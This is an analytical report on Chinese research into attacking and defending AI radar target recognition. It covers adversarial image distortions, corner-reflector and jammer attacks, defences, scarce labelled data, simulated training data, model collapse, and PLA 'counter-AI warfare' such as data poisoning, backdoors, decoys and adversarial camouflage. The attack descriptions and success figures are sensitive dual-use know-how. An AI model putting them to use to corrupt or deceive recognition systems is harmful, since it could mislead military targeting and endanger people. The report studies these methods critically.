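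The newest Chinese attack alters the radar image rather than using physical objects. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), by Zhang, Qin and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, stretches the image without adding anything to it. It stretches the vehicle a little and the surroundings more, because a map of the areas that most influenced a network's answer showed that the network relied more on the background than on the vehicle. The attack succeeded 78.6% of the time on average against eight networks to which the researchers had full access, compared with 74.1% for the next best method they tested.

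Zhang and colleagues also attacked a network trained on pixel attacks. The attack's success rate fell from 81.7% to 63.0%, so this training helped more against stretching than it had helped NUDT's network against added reflections. A real landscape cannot be stretched, and Zhang and colleagues concede that carrying out the attack physically "remains challenging". They suggest that deceptive jamming, which feeds a radar false echoes, may one day offer a way to do it. They plan to build the stretching into a model of the radar's signal processing, which is roughly where Peng and colleagues began in 2022.

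## Defences for radar recognition and the gap between simulation and field

Peng and colleagues defended their network by training it on attacked images, which changes the network itself. Other defences clean each image before the network receives it, or check the network's output for signs of an attack. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) groups published defences into these three types and gives a drawback of each. It is the second of two NUDT reviews in the *Journal of Radars*. The first, by Sun and colleagues (2021), lists 60 defences, all from research on ordinary images. Gao and colleagues list nine that researchers had tried in radar recognition, although the test set they give for one consists of aerial photographs.

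### Cleaning the input

One cleaning method deletes pixels at random, then uses a second network to fill the gaps from the remaining pixels before the recognition network labels the rebuilt image. This weakens an adversarial pattern made up of many tiny changes. If 10,000 changes shift a score by 5, deleting half of them cuts the shift to about 2.5, even before the second network fills the gaps. The outline of a tank in a photograph survives because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information.

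*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) describes radar images as sparse, with little redundancy. If a single bright pixel distinguishes two types of vehicle, deleting half of the pixels removes it half of the time, and the second network has little information in the dark pixels around it from which to rebuild it. Accordingly, Gao and colleagues identify lower accuracy on clean images as the drawback of input defences.

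Cleaning also works best against changes that resemble noise. In Peng and colleagues' tests, smoothing stopped the best pixel attack but not the added reflections.

A newer filter from Northwestern Polytechnical University uses radar physics. *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) reports over 90% accuracy on MSTAR under weak changes and above 60% under stronger ones. Filters of this type need computing power when they run. Arun, Soni and Raj (2026), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning*, warn that defences built on generative networks use more memory and add delay, which makes them hard to run on small onboard computers.

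### Training or redesigning the model

TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, divides a network's errors under attack into two parts. Natural errors are images that the network gets wrong even when nobody has altered them. Boundary errors are images that it gets right until an attacker alters them. In simplified form, the training program minimizes

natural error + β × boundary error,

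where the engineer chooses β. A larger β makes the network harder to fool but less accurate on clean images.

Suppose a network trained with a small β makes 4 natural and 30 boundary errors per 100 images, and one trained with a large β makes 9 and 15 (invented figures). If the enemy alters a share q of all images, the expected errors per 100 are 4 + 30q for the first network and 9 + 15q for the second. The second, more robust network therefore makes fewer errors only if the enemy alters more than a third of the images. An army that expected few attacks could reasonably choose the less robust network, unless the altered images were the most important ones.

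Gao and colleagues say the main drawback of adversarial training is that it takes a long time. The program has to keep attacking the training images as the network changes, and 20 attack steps per image take roughly 20 times the usual computation. The trained network also fails if the enemy calculates a new attack against it. But Gao and colleagues cite a study in which adversarial training also improved recognition under random noise and phase errors in the radar signal, so it might be useful even without an enemy attack.

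Changing a network's structure can affect its robustness as much as changing its training. *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports results for one attack on ten networks. The attack fooled the eight convolutional networks between 60% and 83% of the time. It fooled the two transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another instead of relying on small sliding filters, only 15% and 31% of the time. Transformers may be more robust, or this attack may be poorly suited to them.

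*ARMOR* (2026) designs the network together with the hardware that runs it, because most earlier work on robust radar recognition paid little attention to efficiency. But it defines robustness as accuracy under a standard pixel attack. When Peng and colleagues trained a network on such an attack, it became hardly any better at resisting added reflections.

### SAR-BagNet and what an operator can see

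In *SAR-BagNet* (2022), Li, Feng and colleagues redesigned a network so that people could follow its decisions. They argue that convolutional networks are not reliable or credible enough because they are opaque, and that this limits their use on radar images. The work comes from the early-warning department of the PLA's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, according to the paper's journal page.

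An ordinary network mixes information from the whole picture before it answers, so engineers can only estimate afterwards which parts mattered. A network of the BagNet type scores many small patches separately and then averages the scores:

S(label) = [s₁(label) + s₂(label) + … + s_P(label)] ÷ P

Here P is the number of patches, and s₁(label) is the support that the first patch gives to a label. Because the total is a plain average, each patch's contribution is exact. The program can show these contributions as a heat map over the radar image. The operator has some reason to accept the label "tank" if its strongest support comes from the vehicle, and a reason to check it if that support comes from the surrounding ground.

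The second case is common. Gao and colleagues describe a follow-up study that used SAR-BagNet to examine how the network recognised targets and found that the background contributed substantially to the labels. After adversarial training, the network relied mainly on the vehicle. The data are the likely cause. Lemeire and colleagues point out that all MSTAR images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene from different angles. A network can therefore learn to identify a vehicle partly by the ground around it, which would not help in any other location.

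A heat map shows which part of an image the model relied on, but not whether that part is genuine. If someone bolts a reflector to a turret, the map will correctly show that the model relied on the turret. Gao and colleagues also note that engineers have to alter the network's structure to use such a design, so they can't easily add it to the standard models already in use.

### Checking the output

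A detector at the output looks for signs that an attacker has altered the image. The worked example here is the energy score, which a program calculates from the raw scores that a network gives each label before it converts them to percentages. In its usual form,

E = −ln[exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_k)],

where s₁ to s_k are the raw scores for the k labels. Suppose a clean image gets scores of 12, 6 and 5, and an altered one gets 5, −1 and −2. The differences between the scores are the same, so the network reports 99.7% confidence both times. But the energy is about −12 for the clean image and −5 for the altered one. A detector that flags everything above −8 would catch the altered image.

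*Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* (2022), by Zhang Zhiwei, Gao Xunzhang and others at NUDT, applies the idea to radar images in which the changes are close to the vehicle. The method assumes that the defender already knows which region the attacker may have changed, according to the 2023 review, which Zhang and Gao co-wrote, but an enemy would not disclose this.

Detection generally gets worse as an attacker's changes to an image get smaller. Zhang and colleagues at Fudan argue that because radar images are sparse, an attacker has to make stronger, more visible changes than in a photograph, which may make attacks on radar easier to detect.

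False alarms are a problem even for a good detector. If it flags 90% of altered images and only 5% of clean ones, and the enemy has altered 100 images out of 10,000, it raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 85% of its alarms are wrong. Gao and colleagues list a more basic drawback, which is that a detector can't identify the vehicle. It has to work alongside a recognition network, and an enemy who only wanted to keep a tank from being identified may not mind setting off an alarm.

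In March 2026, Shen and Chen of the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute and Zhong of the national laboratory for automatic target recognition in Changsha published a defence that acts in all three places. *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks* applies it to range profiles, which are graphs of echo strength against distance along the radar's line of sight. On 6,000 measured samples, the defence cut the success rate of attacks to 9.2%. It lowered accuracy on clean data by 2.1 percentage points and added less than 20% to the processing time. Both penalties are much smaller than the 2023 review would suggest. Although the radar data were real, the researchers still computed the attacks on stored data.

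### What the defences have been tested against

The tests listed in Gao and colleagues' tables were narrow. Of the 14 attacks on two-dimensional radar images, 13 used the MSTAR dataset, and nine assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the network. Only three were based on the physics of radar scattering, and those dealt with a single image of a stationary vehicle.

The tests of the defences were even less demanding. Eight of the nine defences were tested only against general-purpose attacks from research on photographs. The exception was Peng and colleagues' training on added reflections. A high score for any of the other eight therefore means mainly that it withstood attacks of little use on a battlefield. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that most of the work is still limited to algorithms and theory, that the attacks lack a reliable physical form, and that they are far from practical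 use.

They end with five open problems:

- **Range profiles.** Researchers had published four attacks on them by 2023 but no defence. Gao and colleagues suggested borrowing from speech recognition, which also deals with one-dimensional signals. Shen and colleagues have since supplied a defence.
- **Recognition from few images.** An army usually has few pictures of enemy vehicles, so its engineers often start from a network that someone else has trained, which may contain a backdoor. Gao and colleagues knew of no public work on backdoors in radar recognition. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMo-IABA*, have now published one for SAR images, with a trigger designed to be invisible.
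- **Detection networks.** Most attacks target only the classifier. The 2026 attenuation patch attacks the earlier search for targets in a wide scene. It weakens the target's echo, using an idea from barrage jamming, which drowns a radar in noise, and its inventors tested it on a set of ship images.
- **New vehicles and disguised ones.** A strange image may show a type of vehicle missing from the training set, which engineers would want to add, or an altered picture of a known type, which they would want to discard. Existing detectors flag both without telling them apart.
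- **Physical form.** Someone still has to build an object or a jammer that produces the calculated change in a real echo, and that works on radars of different resolutions.

Work on detection networks and physical form would again help attackers as well as defenders.

### From simulation towards a flight

Chinese researchers have taken more account of radar physics since 2023. Ruan and colleagues share Cui and colleagues' objection to attacks such as SMGAA, and propose changing the target's reflections or transmitting a calculated signal instead. In one experiment, they tested a network that distinguished a T-72 tank from a BMP-2 infantry vehicle. Adding corner reflectors fooled it 12.2% of the time, and also adjusting the roughness of the reflectors' surfaces raised the figure to 85.6%. To build such reflectors, a workshop would have to find a material that matches the roughness set in software.

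*An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition* instead adds a jammer's signal to the vehicle's echo. The attack succeeded 90.88% of the time on average, but this test also used MSTAR images and a computer model of the imaging process.

Lemeire and colleagues' Australian simulation, first posted in November 2025, drops the usual assumption that the attacker knows which direction the radar will look from. It uses four metal corner reflectors, 30 centimetres on a side, set 90 degrees apart so that one always faces the radar. A search program chooses their positions and tilts. Against AConvNet, the attack succeeded 69.1% of the time with four reflectors, 40.7% with three and 82.2% with eight.

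Knowing the radar's viewing angle makes the attack far easier. An attacker who knew it exactly needed only one reflector to succeed 99.2% of the time, although each arrangement was tested on the same image that the program had used to design it. When the true angle could differ from the attacker's estimate by up to 45 degrees, one reflector worked 47.3% of the time. High success rates from earlier studies of single images are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a vehicle that a radar may approach from any side.

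Lemeire and colleagues list several ways their simulation could differ from reality. The simulation leaves out echoes that bounce between the hull and the reflectors, as well as cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. Reflectors at the calculated positions might obstruct a moving part or an optical sensor. They must also be placed precisely at those positions, and if the vehicle shifted against its background, the crew would have to remount and realign them by hand.

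In a version revised around October 2026, Lemeire and colleagues still knew of no such attack tested in flight, and no later public report of one is known.

Cost alone doesn't explain the gap, because corner reflectors are cheap and private companies already operate radar satellites. By June 2025, the Finnish company ICEYE had 48 and the American company Capella Space had seven. Researchers may prefer MSTAR because it is free and lets them compare results with earlier papers. An army with its own radar aircraft could run a trial more easily than a university, but would have little reason to publish the result.

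## Scarce labelled data and simulated training data

Radar researchers keep using MSTAR partly because labelled images of military vehicles are hard to get. An army cannot take controlled radar images of an opponent's tanks from every angle. The PLA also lacks other kinds of battle data, and Chinese defence experts have complained about this at length.

### What the PLA's experts say is missing

China last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam, long before its weapons collected digital data. Several authors in Bresnick's sample of 59 articles therefore worry that the PLA has no suitable combat data for training intelligent weapons. Exercises can supply data, but they lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a weapon trained on exercise data may behave differently in a war. Some authors also expect future battles to differ so much from any training ground that this data will be hard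 to use. Simulating battles instead takes time and money.

Military systems also generate far less data than civilian products. A carmaker can collect video from thousands of cars every day, but a missile may fly only a few times before a war starts.

Even a war might not solve the shortage of labelled data, because some researchers argue that the confusion of battle and enemy deception make it hard to label combat data credibly. Suppose a drone films a strike on what its crew reports as a tank, but the object was an inflatable decoy. If an engineer labels the image "tank", the next network will be trained to classify decoys as tanks. Wrong labels also make test scores inaccurate. If 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a network that identifies every vehicle correctly will score only 90%.

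Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy write that the PLA still records some data on paper and seldom digitizes it, which introduces errors and keeps other units from training their systems on it. Others say the PLA keeps poor track of the data it has, so its own organizations and its suppliers can't easily find out what exists. Its services also have trouble sharing data with one another. *China's AI/ML Data Environment* (2025), by NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, names isolated stores of data and local protectionism as obstacles to Chinese AI in general, not only in the military.

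The PLA has plenty of raw data but lacks relevant data with reliable labels. Some authors cited by Bresnick complain that its sensors and weapons produce more data than the PLA can process in real time, and that it struggles to combine information from radar, cameras and sonar.

Bresnick lists data among the problems that may be especially relevant to the PLA. The authors mostly warn of poor performance, since a model that has learned from too few situations tends to fail in new ones. A few also doubt that data can ever give a weapon experience of combat, in which case collecting more would not be enough.

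One proposal is for the PLA to collect and manage its data more carefully and hire commercial firms to help process it. Others are to use methods that need fewer labelled examples and to supply human knowledge directly, as a network of facts that a machine can read. Radar researchers at NUDT have tried several ways of coping with scarce data and published the results.

### Why high scores on MSTAR can mislead

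MSTAR stands for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored it in the 1990s, and an aircraft collected the images with a radar that could separate points about 30 centimetres apart. The public set covers ten types of vehicle: nine Soviet designs, including two tanks and a truck, and a bulldozer. *ATRNet-STAR*, a 2025 NUDT paper by Liu, Li and colleagues, gives the set's size as 14,557 images. Another paper from the same group gives 14,577, so one figure is probably a misprint.

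In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and then labels 3,203 images taken from 15 degrees. (Peng and colleagues used fewer because they left out extra variants of two vehicles.) *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022), a French study, explains that this is easier than it sounds because both sets show the same vehicles with the same equipment, in the same places and from almost the same directions. Recognizing the background therefore helps the network.

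The best networks now score nearly 99%. An improvement of 0.2 percentage points means about six more correct answers out of 3,203, too few to show which method is better. More than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR, according to Liu and colleagues. *SAR-GTR* (2025) calls the set insufficient for judging current methods and uses its Chinese successor.

### ATRNet-STAR

NUDT built that successor, ATRNet-STAR, between April 2023 and October 2024. It hired a Beijing company to fly a drone carrying radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses and trucks, in a city, a factory, a wood and two kinds of open ground. The radar recorded the vehicles from four angles above the horizontal and in two radar bands. Fourteen people then spent about four months labelling the images. They could trust the labels because they had records of where each vehicle stood. An army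 would not have such records for an enemy's tanks.

The paper counts 194,324 images in ATRNet-STAR, over 13 times as many as in MSTAR. But this total includes nearly every picture twice, once as the radar recorded it and once projected onto the ground, so there are about 97,000 without the duplicates. The radar also recorded each view in four polarizations, meaning combinations of the directions in which the outgoing and returning waves vibrate. ATRNet-STAR has about 24,000 pictures in the one polarization that MSTAR includes, so its main advantage over MSTAR is variety.

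Liu and colleagues used the set to test ten networks, including SARATR-X, which NUDT had developed earlier. The table shows the percentage of vehicles identified correctly.

| Difference between training and test images | SARATR-X | Best of the ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| None: both mix all conditions | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Different radar band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Different polarization | 84.6% | 84.6% |
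| Steeper viewing angle | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Vehicle seen from other sides | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Trained on open ground, tested in city, factory and wood | 19.5% | 33.6% |
| The same, wood only | 2.7% | 27.6% |

In the wood, SARATR-X did barely better than random guessing among 40 types, which would be right 2.5% of the time. Most of the drop in unfamiliar scenes must come from the change of surroundings. Training on fewer images (19,584 instead of 68,091) could explain part of it, but in another test SARATR-X scored 85.2% after training on only 18,071 images, with 50 types to tell apart.

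HDANet, the network that performed best on new scenes, was also trained to outline the vehicle, which helps separate the vehicle from the clutter around it. It was still wrong about two-thirds of the time. Liu and colleagues write that they have found no good method for handling changes in scene or angle.

An officer who knew only the MSTAR scores would trust such software far too much. NUDT published figures showing how badly its own model can fail, which is good evidence that its researchers understand the problem. But the dataset contains no military vehicles, so the figures don't measure how well the PLA's own software recognizes tanks.

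### Learning from few labels

Transfer learning starts with a network that has already learned a related task from many images. Engineers keep its early layers, which are useful for almost any target, and retrain the later ones on the few images they have. Liu and colleagues tried this by training networks on ATRNet-STAR and then retraining them on five labelled images of each type from other radar datasets. The earlier training helped with vehicles and aircraft but made little difference with ships.

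Few-shot learning means learning to recognise a new type from a handful of labelled examples. In one common method, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The program averages the lists for five labelled images of each vehicle, such as a tank, and gives a new image the label whose average is closest to the new image's list. To add a vehicle, engineers only have to calculate another average. With radar, the method can fail if all five images show the tank from the front, because their average may be far from the list for a side view.

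Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels. The training program hides parts of each image and has the network predict what is missing, and the hidden parts serve as the correct answers. To fill in half of a ship, the network has to learn something about how ships look. Engineers then add a final layer and train it on a small labelled set.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SARATR-X*, trained a network on 186,600 radar images from 14 public sets. The network had already learned to fill in missing parts of ordinary photographs. Because training can be wasted on predicting speckle, the random grain in radar images, they had the network predict the edges of objects instead of the pixels themselves.

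Ordinary edge detection subtracts the brightness on one side of a point from the brightness on the other. This works badly with speckle, which multiplies brightness by a random factor and so causes the largest differences in the brightest areas. Suppose speckle makes two neighbouring patches of a tank's hull 200 and 240 units bright, while a real edge in a darker area separates 20 from 30. Subtraction gives 40 for the speckle and 10 for the real edge. Li and colleagues use a ratio:

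G = log(M₁ ÷ M₂),

where M₁ and M₂ are the average brightness on the two sides. The ratio is 1.2 for the speckle and 1.5 for the edge, so the real edge now stands out. The program calculates it horizontally and vertically, over areas of three sizes.

The team measured each step's contribution on 25 types of vehicle, ship and aircraft, with five labelled images of each. Pretraining on photographs alone gave 53.0% accuracy, and pretraining on radar images alone gave 64.9%. Using both raised accuracy to 71.5%, and adding edge prediction raised it to 76.5%.

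On MSTAR, SARATR-X scored 85.2% with one labelled image per vehicle type and 95.9% with five, compared with previous bests of 80.7% and 90.3%. Li and colleagues removed the test images from the pretraining set, but it still included other MSTAR images of the same vehicles on the same ground, so the network had already trained on many unlabelled pictures of its targets. Accuracy would probably be lower if engineers had only one image of a new enemy tank. When the test vehicles were different versions of those in the labelled images, accuracy with one image per type fell to 65.3%, even though the network had only four types to choose from.

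### Training on simulated images

If real images are missing, engineers can calculate artificial ones from the physics of radar. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Engineers take a three-dimensional model of a vehicle and assign a material, such as metal or rubber, to each surface.
2. A program sends simulated rays from the radar's direction and follows them as they bounce between the vehicle and the ground.
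3. It calculates the echo that each ray sends back and where that echo belongs in the image.
4. It blurs the result to match the radar's resolution and adds noise.
5. It turns the vehicle slightly and starts again.

Nobody has to label the data by hand, and the labels are always correct, because the engineers know which model they loaded. As in weapons testing, the results depend on how closely the simulator matches reality.

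Camus and colleagues measured the gap in 2022, using a simulator their company had developed for the French defence ministry. They downloaded models of the ten MSTAR vehicles and left the errors in, since an army would rarely have exact plans of an enemy's equipment. The truck model was 40 centimetres too long and had no front winch. They had also mistakenly modelled a wooden log on the anti-aircraft gun as metal.

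A standard network trained on these simulated images identified only 23.5% of the real vehicles, whereas similar networks trained on real images score in the high nineties. Part of the loss occurred because every simulated vehicle was exactly in the centre of the image, and the real ones were not. Randomly shifting the training images by a few pixels raised accuracy to 43.1%.

Adversarial training, the defence that Peng and colleagues used against added reflections, raised it further, to 54.5%. It probably helps because a network that has to resist small harmful changes can't rely on fine details, which a simulator is most likely to get wrong. Adding domain randomization brought the result to 75%. This method varies the simulated conditions, such as background and noise, so that real conditions resemble one more variation.

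Earlier research had suggested a much smaller gap. The American SAMPLE dataset pairs real images with simulated ones, and networks trained on its simulated half had scored up to 91.1% on the real half. But SAMPLE's creators had modelled the actual vehicles from the MSTAR trials, using photographs and notes, and had aligned each pair of images. When Camus and colleagues used the best-scoring method on their rougher simulations, it scored 20.3%, or 31.4% with random shifts.

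The networks learned the simulated images well, so the failure appeared only when they were tested on real ones. An army with no real images of an enemy's vehicle might therefore field a network without knowing that it is wrong most of the time.

*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the gap with a faster simulator. The 2022 images had taken two weeks to produce on two ordinary computers. The new simulator made 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card, so the team could try many kinds of ground. Accuracy on real images was 77.9% when the simulation left out echoes that bounce between vehicle and ground, 79.4% with flat ground, and 86.4% with moderately rough soil. Training on nine kinds of rough ground at once and averaging the outputs of five networks gave 87%.

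Camus and colleagues also tested the networks on simulated images, which they distorted to imitate the difference between simulated and real ones. The average score was 93.6%, about seven points higher than on real images, so even this deliberately harsh test overestimated real performance. MSTAR can't be used to test whether the networks would work on different kinds of real ground, because its vehicles apparently all stood in the same field.

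### Combining a few real images with simulation

An army often has some real images, but not enough. *Multi-Level Heterogeneous Knowledge Transfer Network on Forward Scattering Center Model* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from NUDT and Wuhan University, tested this case on two infantry carriers and a tank, with ten real images of each vehicle and 360 simulated examples. The simulated examples were lists of reflecting points, calculated from a three-dimensional model with the same kind of formula that Peng and colleagues used for their attack. These lists contain no background or noise that a network could learn by mistake.

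A network trained on the 30 real images alone was right on 77.8% of the 587 test images. Simply adding the simulated data lowered this to 75.6%. The difference is about 13 images and could be chance, but more than a thousand extra examples did not improve accuracy.

The team then changed how the network combined the two kinds of data. One part filters out information that does not help distinguish the vehicles. Another makes the real and simulated descriptions of the same vehicle more alike, and those of different vehicles less alike. A third copies the pattern of similarities between vehicles from the simulation. Each part helped on its own, and together they raised accuracy to 85.7%.

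That figure is the best from the settings the team tried, so it may slightly overstate the accuracy, although many other settings stayed above 80%. The network reached 100% when trained on all the real images, about 230 per vehicle. Simulation therefore recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to the shortage of real images.

### Models that learn from other models' output

Engineers can also produce extra training data with generative AI, which imitates existing examples instead of calculating echoes from physics. In 2026 Meta-Defense's *Defense AI Models at Risk of Collapse According to Chinese Researchers* reported a warning from China that such data could make security and defence systems less reliable through model collapse, in which models trained over several generations on their own output become more uniform, more biased and less accurate.

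Suppose 1% of a set of radar images show tanks partly hidden by trees, and a generator produces 100 new images in the same proportions. The chance that none shows a hidden tank is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a generator trained only on those 100 images will never produce a hidden tank, and neither will its successors. Larger sets slow this loss, but rare cases still tend to disappear first, and an enemy can exploit those cases.

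Meta-Defense cites a paper in *Nature* which found that repeated training on uncontrolled generated data can make generative models collapse. It also cites work that Quentin Bertrand and others presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, which found that retraining can remain stable if the first model is good enough and enough of the training data is real. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes a newer study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that reached a similar conclusion and proposed a way to contain the problem.

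The Chinese warning is much harder to assess. Meta-Defense names no Chinese researcher, institution or paper, and describes no military system that has degraded. It also presents an Apple study from June 2025 and an Anthropic announcement from April 2026 as if both had appeared within a few days of each other. The article is weak evidence that anyone in the PLA is worried, and none that Chinese military models are collapsing.

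The warning also does not fit the radar simulations well. A simulator that calculates echoes does not learn from its own images, so its errors stay the same however often engineers run it. Engineers would risk collapse if they enlarged a small radar dataset with a generative network, trained the next generator on the result, and kept repeating this without new measurements.

Chinese military researchers already train language models on the output of other models. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, summarized in *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), found widespread use of distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a stronger one. A single round of distillation isn't model collapse, because the stronger model did not learn from the smaller one. But the small model can inherit the stronger one's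 mistakes. If its answers later enter the records the PLA uses for training, engineers may have trouble telling them from real data.

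## Camouflage and deception against an adversary's AI

False or mislabelled records can accidentally damage an army's AI. PLA writers also want to deliberately damage an enemy's AI, through what they call counter-AI warfare (反人工智能作战). The term covers any operation meant to mislead, corrupt or overload an opponent's AI.

*PLA Daily* published an article on the subject by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie on 20 May 2025. *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025) lists it among seven pieces on data in warfare that the newspaper ran that month, and summarizes it as calling for strategies against AI because adversaries such as the United States will rely heavily on AI in future wars. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), published by the American news site Defense One, gives a fuller English account of a May *PLA Daily* article that is almost certainly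 the same one.

### Data, algorithms and computing power

The article divides an opponent's AI into three targets: data, algorithms and computing power. It argues that the surest way to "break intelligence" is to attack all three at once.

An army can attack the data used by an enemy's AI during a battle or long before it. During a battle, it can change what the enemy's sensors record, for example by making one vehicle look like another type to radar, cameras and heat sensors. Singer and Graham report that the disguise includes imitating the other vehicle's engine vibration. Before a battle, an army can poison the enemy's training data. This could affect every copy of the software, but the attacker has to reach the data before the enemy trains the software on it.

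An attacker may need only a small amount of false data to corrupt a model. *China Youth Daily*, a civilian newspaper, reported in July 2026 that corrupting 2% to 3% of a large model's data can make it mistake wolves for sheep. That would be 2,000 to 3,000 images in a set of 100,000. The newspaper does not name the research behind the figure, and the share must vary with the model and with how well the attacker chooses the examples. Military image sets are often much smaller. If engineers have only ten pictures of an enemy vehicle, one planted picture makes up 10% of the set, though ten pictures are easy to check by hand.

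Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in how a model reaches its answers. They include specially made inputs, such as adversarial examples, and attempts to disrupt "reward" signals, the numbers that measure how well a learning program is doing. Many programs use rewards only in training, so an enemy could disrupt these signals in battle only if the program kept learning in the field or still scored each possible plan before choosing one.

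An army can attack computing power by destroying data centres and communication links, which the scheme calls a "hard kill", or by flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise and false signals until the enemy's computers fall behind, which it calls a "soft kill". Suppose a computer can examine 100 possible targets a second and normally receives 80. If decoys and false echoes add another 60 a second, the backlog grows by 40 every second. After a minute, 2,400 possible targets are waiting, and a new one has to wait 24 seconds. By then, a truck travelling at 50 km/h would be more than 300 metres from where the sensor saw it, so the computer could be useless for aiming even if it labelled every target correctly.

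This example suggests why Kang and Li want to attack an enemy's data, models and computing power together. A decoy feeds the enemy false data, may exploit a weakness in its recognition model, and uses computing time even if the model rejects it.

PLA researchers had listed similar techniques a year earlier, in a 2024 study that Singer and Graham cite without naming. It counts data pollution, "reversal", backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks among its soft kills. "Reversal" probably means inferring a model's training data or design from its answers. The study uses "soft kill" broadly, since polluted data and backdoors corrupt a model without overloading a computer.

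In the journal *National Defense Technology*, Tong Shouwei and Huang Shuhai (2024), of a research institute in Chongqing, treat attack and defence as one subject. They examine how intelligent attack relates to intelligent defence and call for faster construction of a system that does both.

### The decoys at Zhurihe and a drone drill

During a night exercise at Zhurihe, a large PLA training ground in Inner Mongolia, the Red Force used decoys to draw fire from the Blue Force, which was playing the enemy. The Red commander later explained that he had spread decoy guns across the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting picked out the decoys, and Blue's strike seemed to destroy one battery after another, but the firing revealed Blue's positions. When Blue began to move to avoid return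 fire, the exercise's controllers stopped the action and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

Decoys can work even against software that rejects many of them. In an invented example, Red has 20 real guns and 60 decoys, and Blue's software recognizes every real gun and rejects two-thirds of the decoys. Blue is left with 40 targets, half of them false. It wastes half its shells, and Red can still use each wasted shot to locate Blue's guns and fire back.

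Singer and Graham don't say when the exercise took place, how many decoys Red used or what software Blue had. They also don't mention a run in which Blue worked without AI. AI-assisted targeting did not prevent the mistake, but the exercise doesn't show that AI caused it, since the same decoys might have fooled officers studying the images themselves.

Chinese drills and research have also aimed to protect the PLA's own side from deception. In August 2023 a PLA Air Force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, and its pilots had to tell them apart. The drill tested people, and the account of it does not mention any recognition software. A 2024 Chinese study presented a framework for unmanned underwater vehicles to recognize and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship.

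Both training accounts come from Chinese military media, which publish such stories to teach lessons, praise units and impress readers at home and abroad. Editors would therefore be less likely to print an account of an exercise in which the decoys failed. The accounts are good evidence of what the PLA wants its units to practise, but this selection makes them poor evidence of how often the deception succeeds.

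### Camouflage for a machine

Ordinary camouflage hides a vehicle from people by matching its colours to the surroundings and breaking up its outline. Adversarial camouflage is a pattern that a program has optimized against a recognition model, keeping whatever changes lower the model's confidence that a vehicle is present. The program ignores how the pattern looks to people unless the designers add that as a second requirement. A garish pattern may therefore hide a car from a model, and ordinary camouflage may fail to do so.

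In general terms, the designer looks for the pattern T that gives the lowest value of

[s(T, v₁) + s(T, v₂) + … + s(T, v_n)] ÷ n.

Here s(T, v₁) is the model's confidence that it sees the painted vehicle in the first view, and n is the number of views, which differ in direction, distance and light. The designer averages over many views because a pattern calculated for one photograph may fail when the camera moves. NUDT's attack on radar recognition had this limitation. However, the average can be low even if the model easily recognizes the vehicle from one angle. If the model's confidence is 5% from nine directions and 95% from the tenth, the average is 14%, but a drone circling the vehicle will probably find it.

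According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), the first method for designing vehicle camouflage against a detector used a simulator to show the detector a painted vehicle. Its inventors alternated between training a second network to predict the detector's score for a given pattern and searching for the pattern with the lowest predicted score. Many newer methods don't need a second network, because their software both draws the vehicle and calculates how each part of the pattern affects the detector's score. Although the review is about self-driving cars, it describes research on fooling vehicle detectors as having a "huge impact on military applications".

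### Studies from military and defence-linked universities

*FCA* (2021), a study of full-coverage camouflage, appears to come partly from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Earlier attacks often used flat patches, which a camera may not see clearly from far away or when part of the car is blocked. *FCA* instead covers the whole surface of a simulated car. The detectors recognized the unpainted car with high confidence, but they mislabelled the camouflaged one or failed to find it. *FCA* beat the earlier attacks in the comparison on every detector tested. It also did better in physical tests, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022).

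The measure of success in *FCA* is stricter towards the detector than a soldier would be. A detector draws a box around each object it finds. Under the usual rule, the box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5, where

overlap = area the two boxes share ÷ area they cover together.

Suppose a detector draws a box of the right size but 40% of the vehicle's length too far to one side. The drawn box and the correct box share 0.6 of the vehicle's area and together cover 1.4, so the overlap is 0.43, which counts as a miss. A person watching the screen would still see a box over more than half of the vehicle. A box in the right place with the wrong label also counts as a miss, but it would still show a person where the vehicle is. An automatic weapon might ignore a tank that its software labels a boat, but a human operator probably would not.

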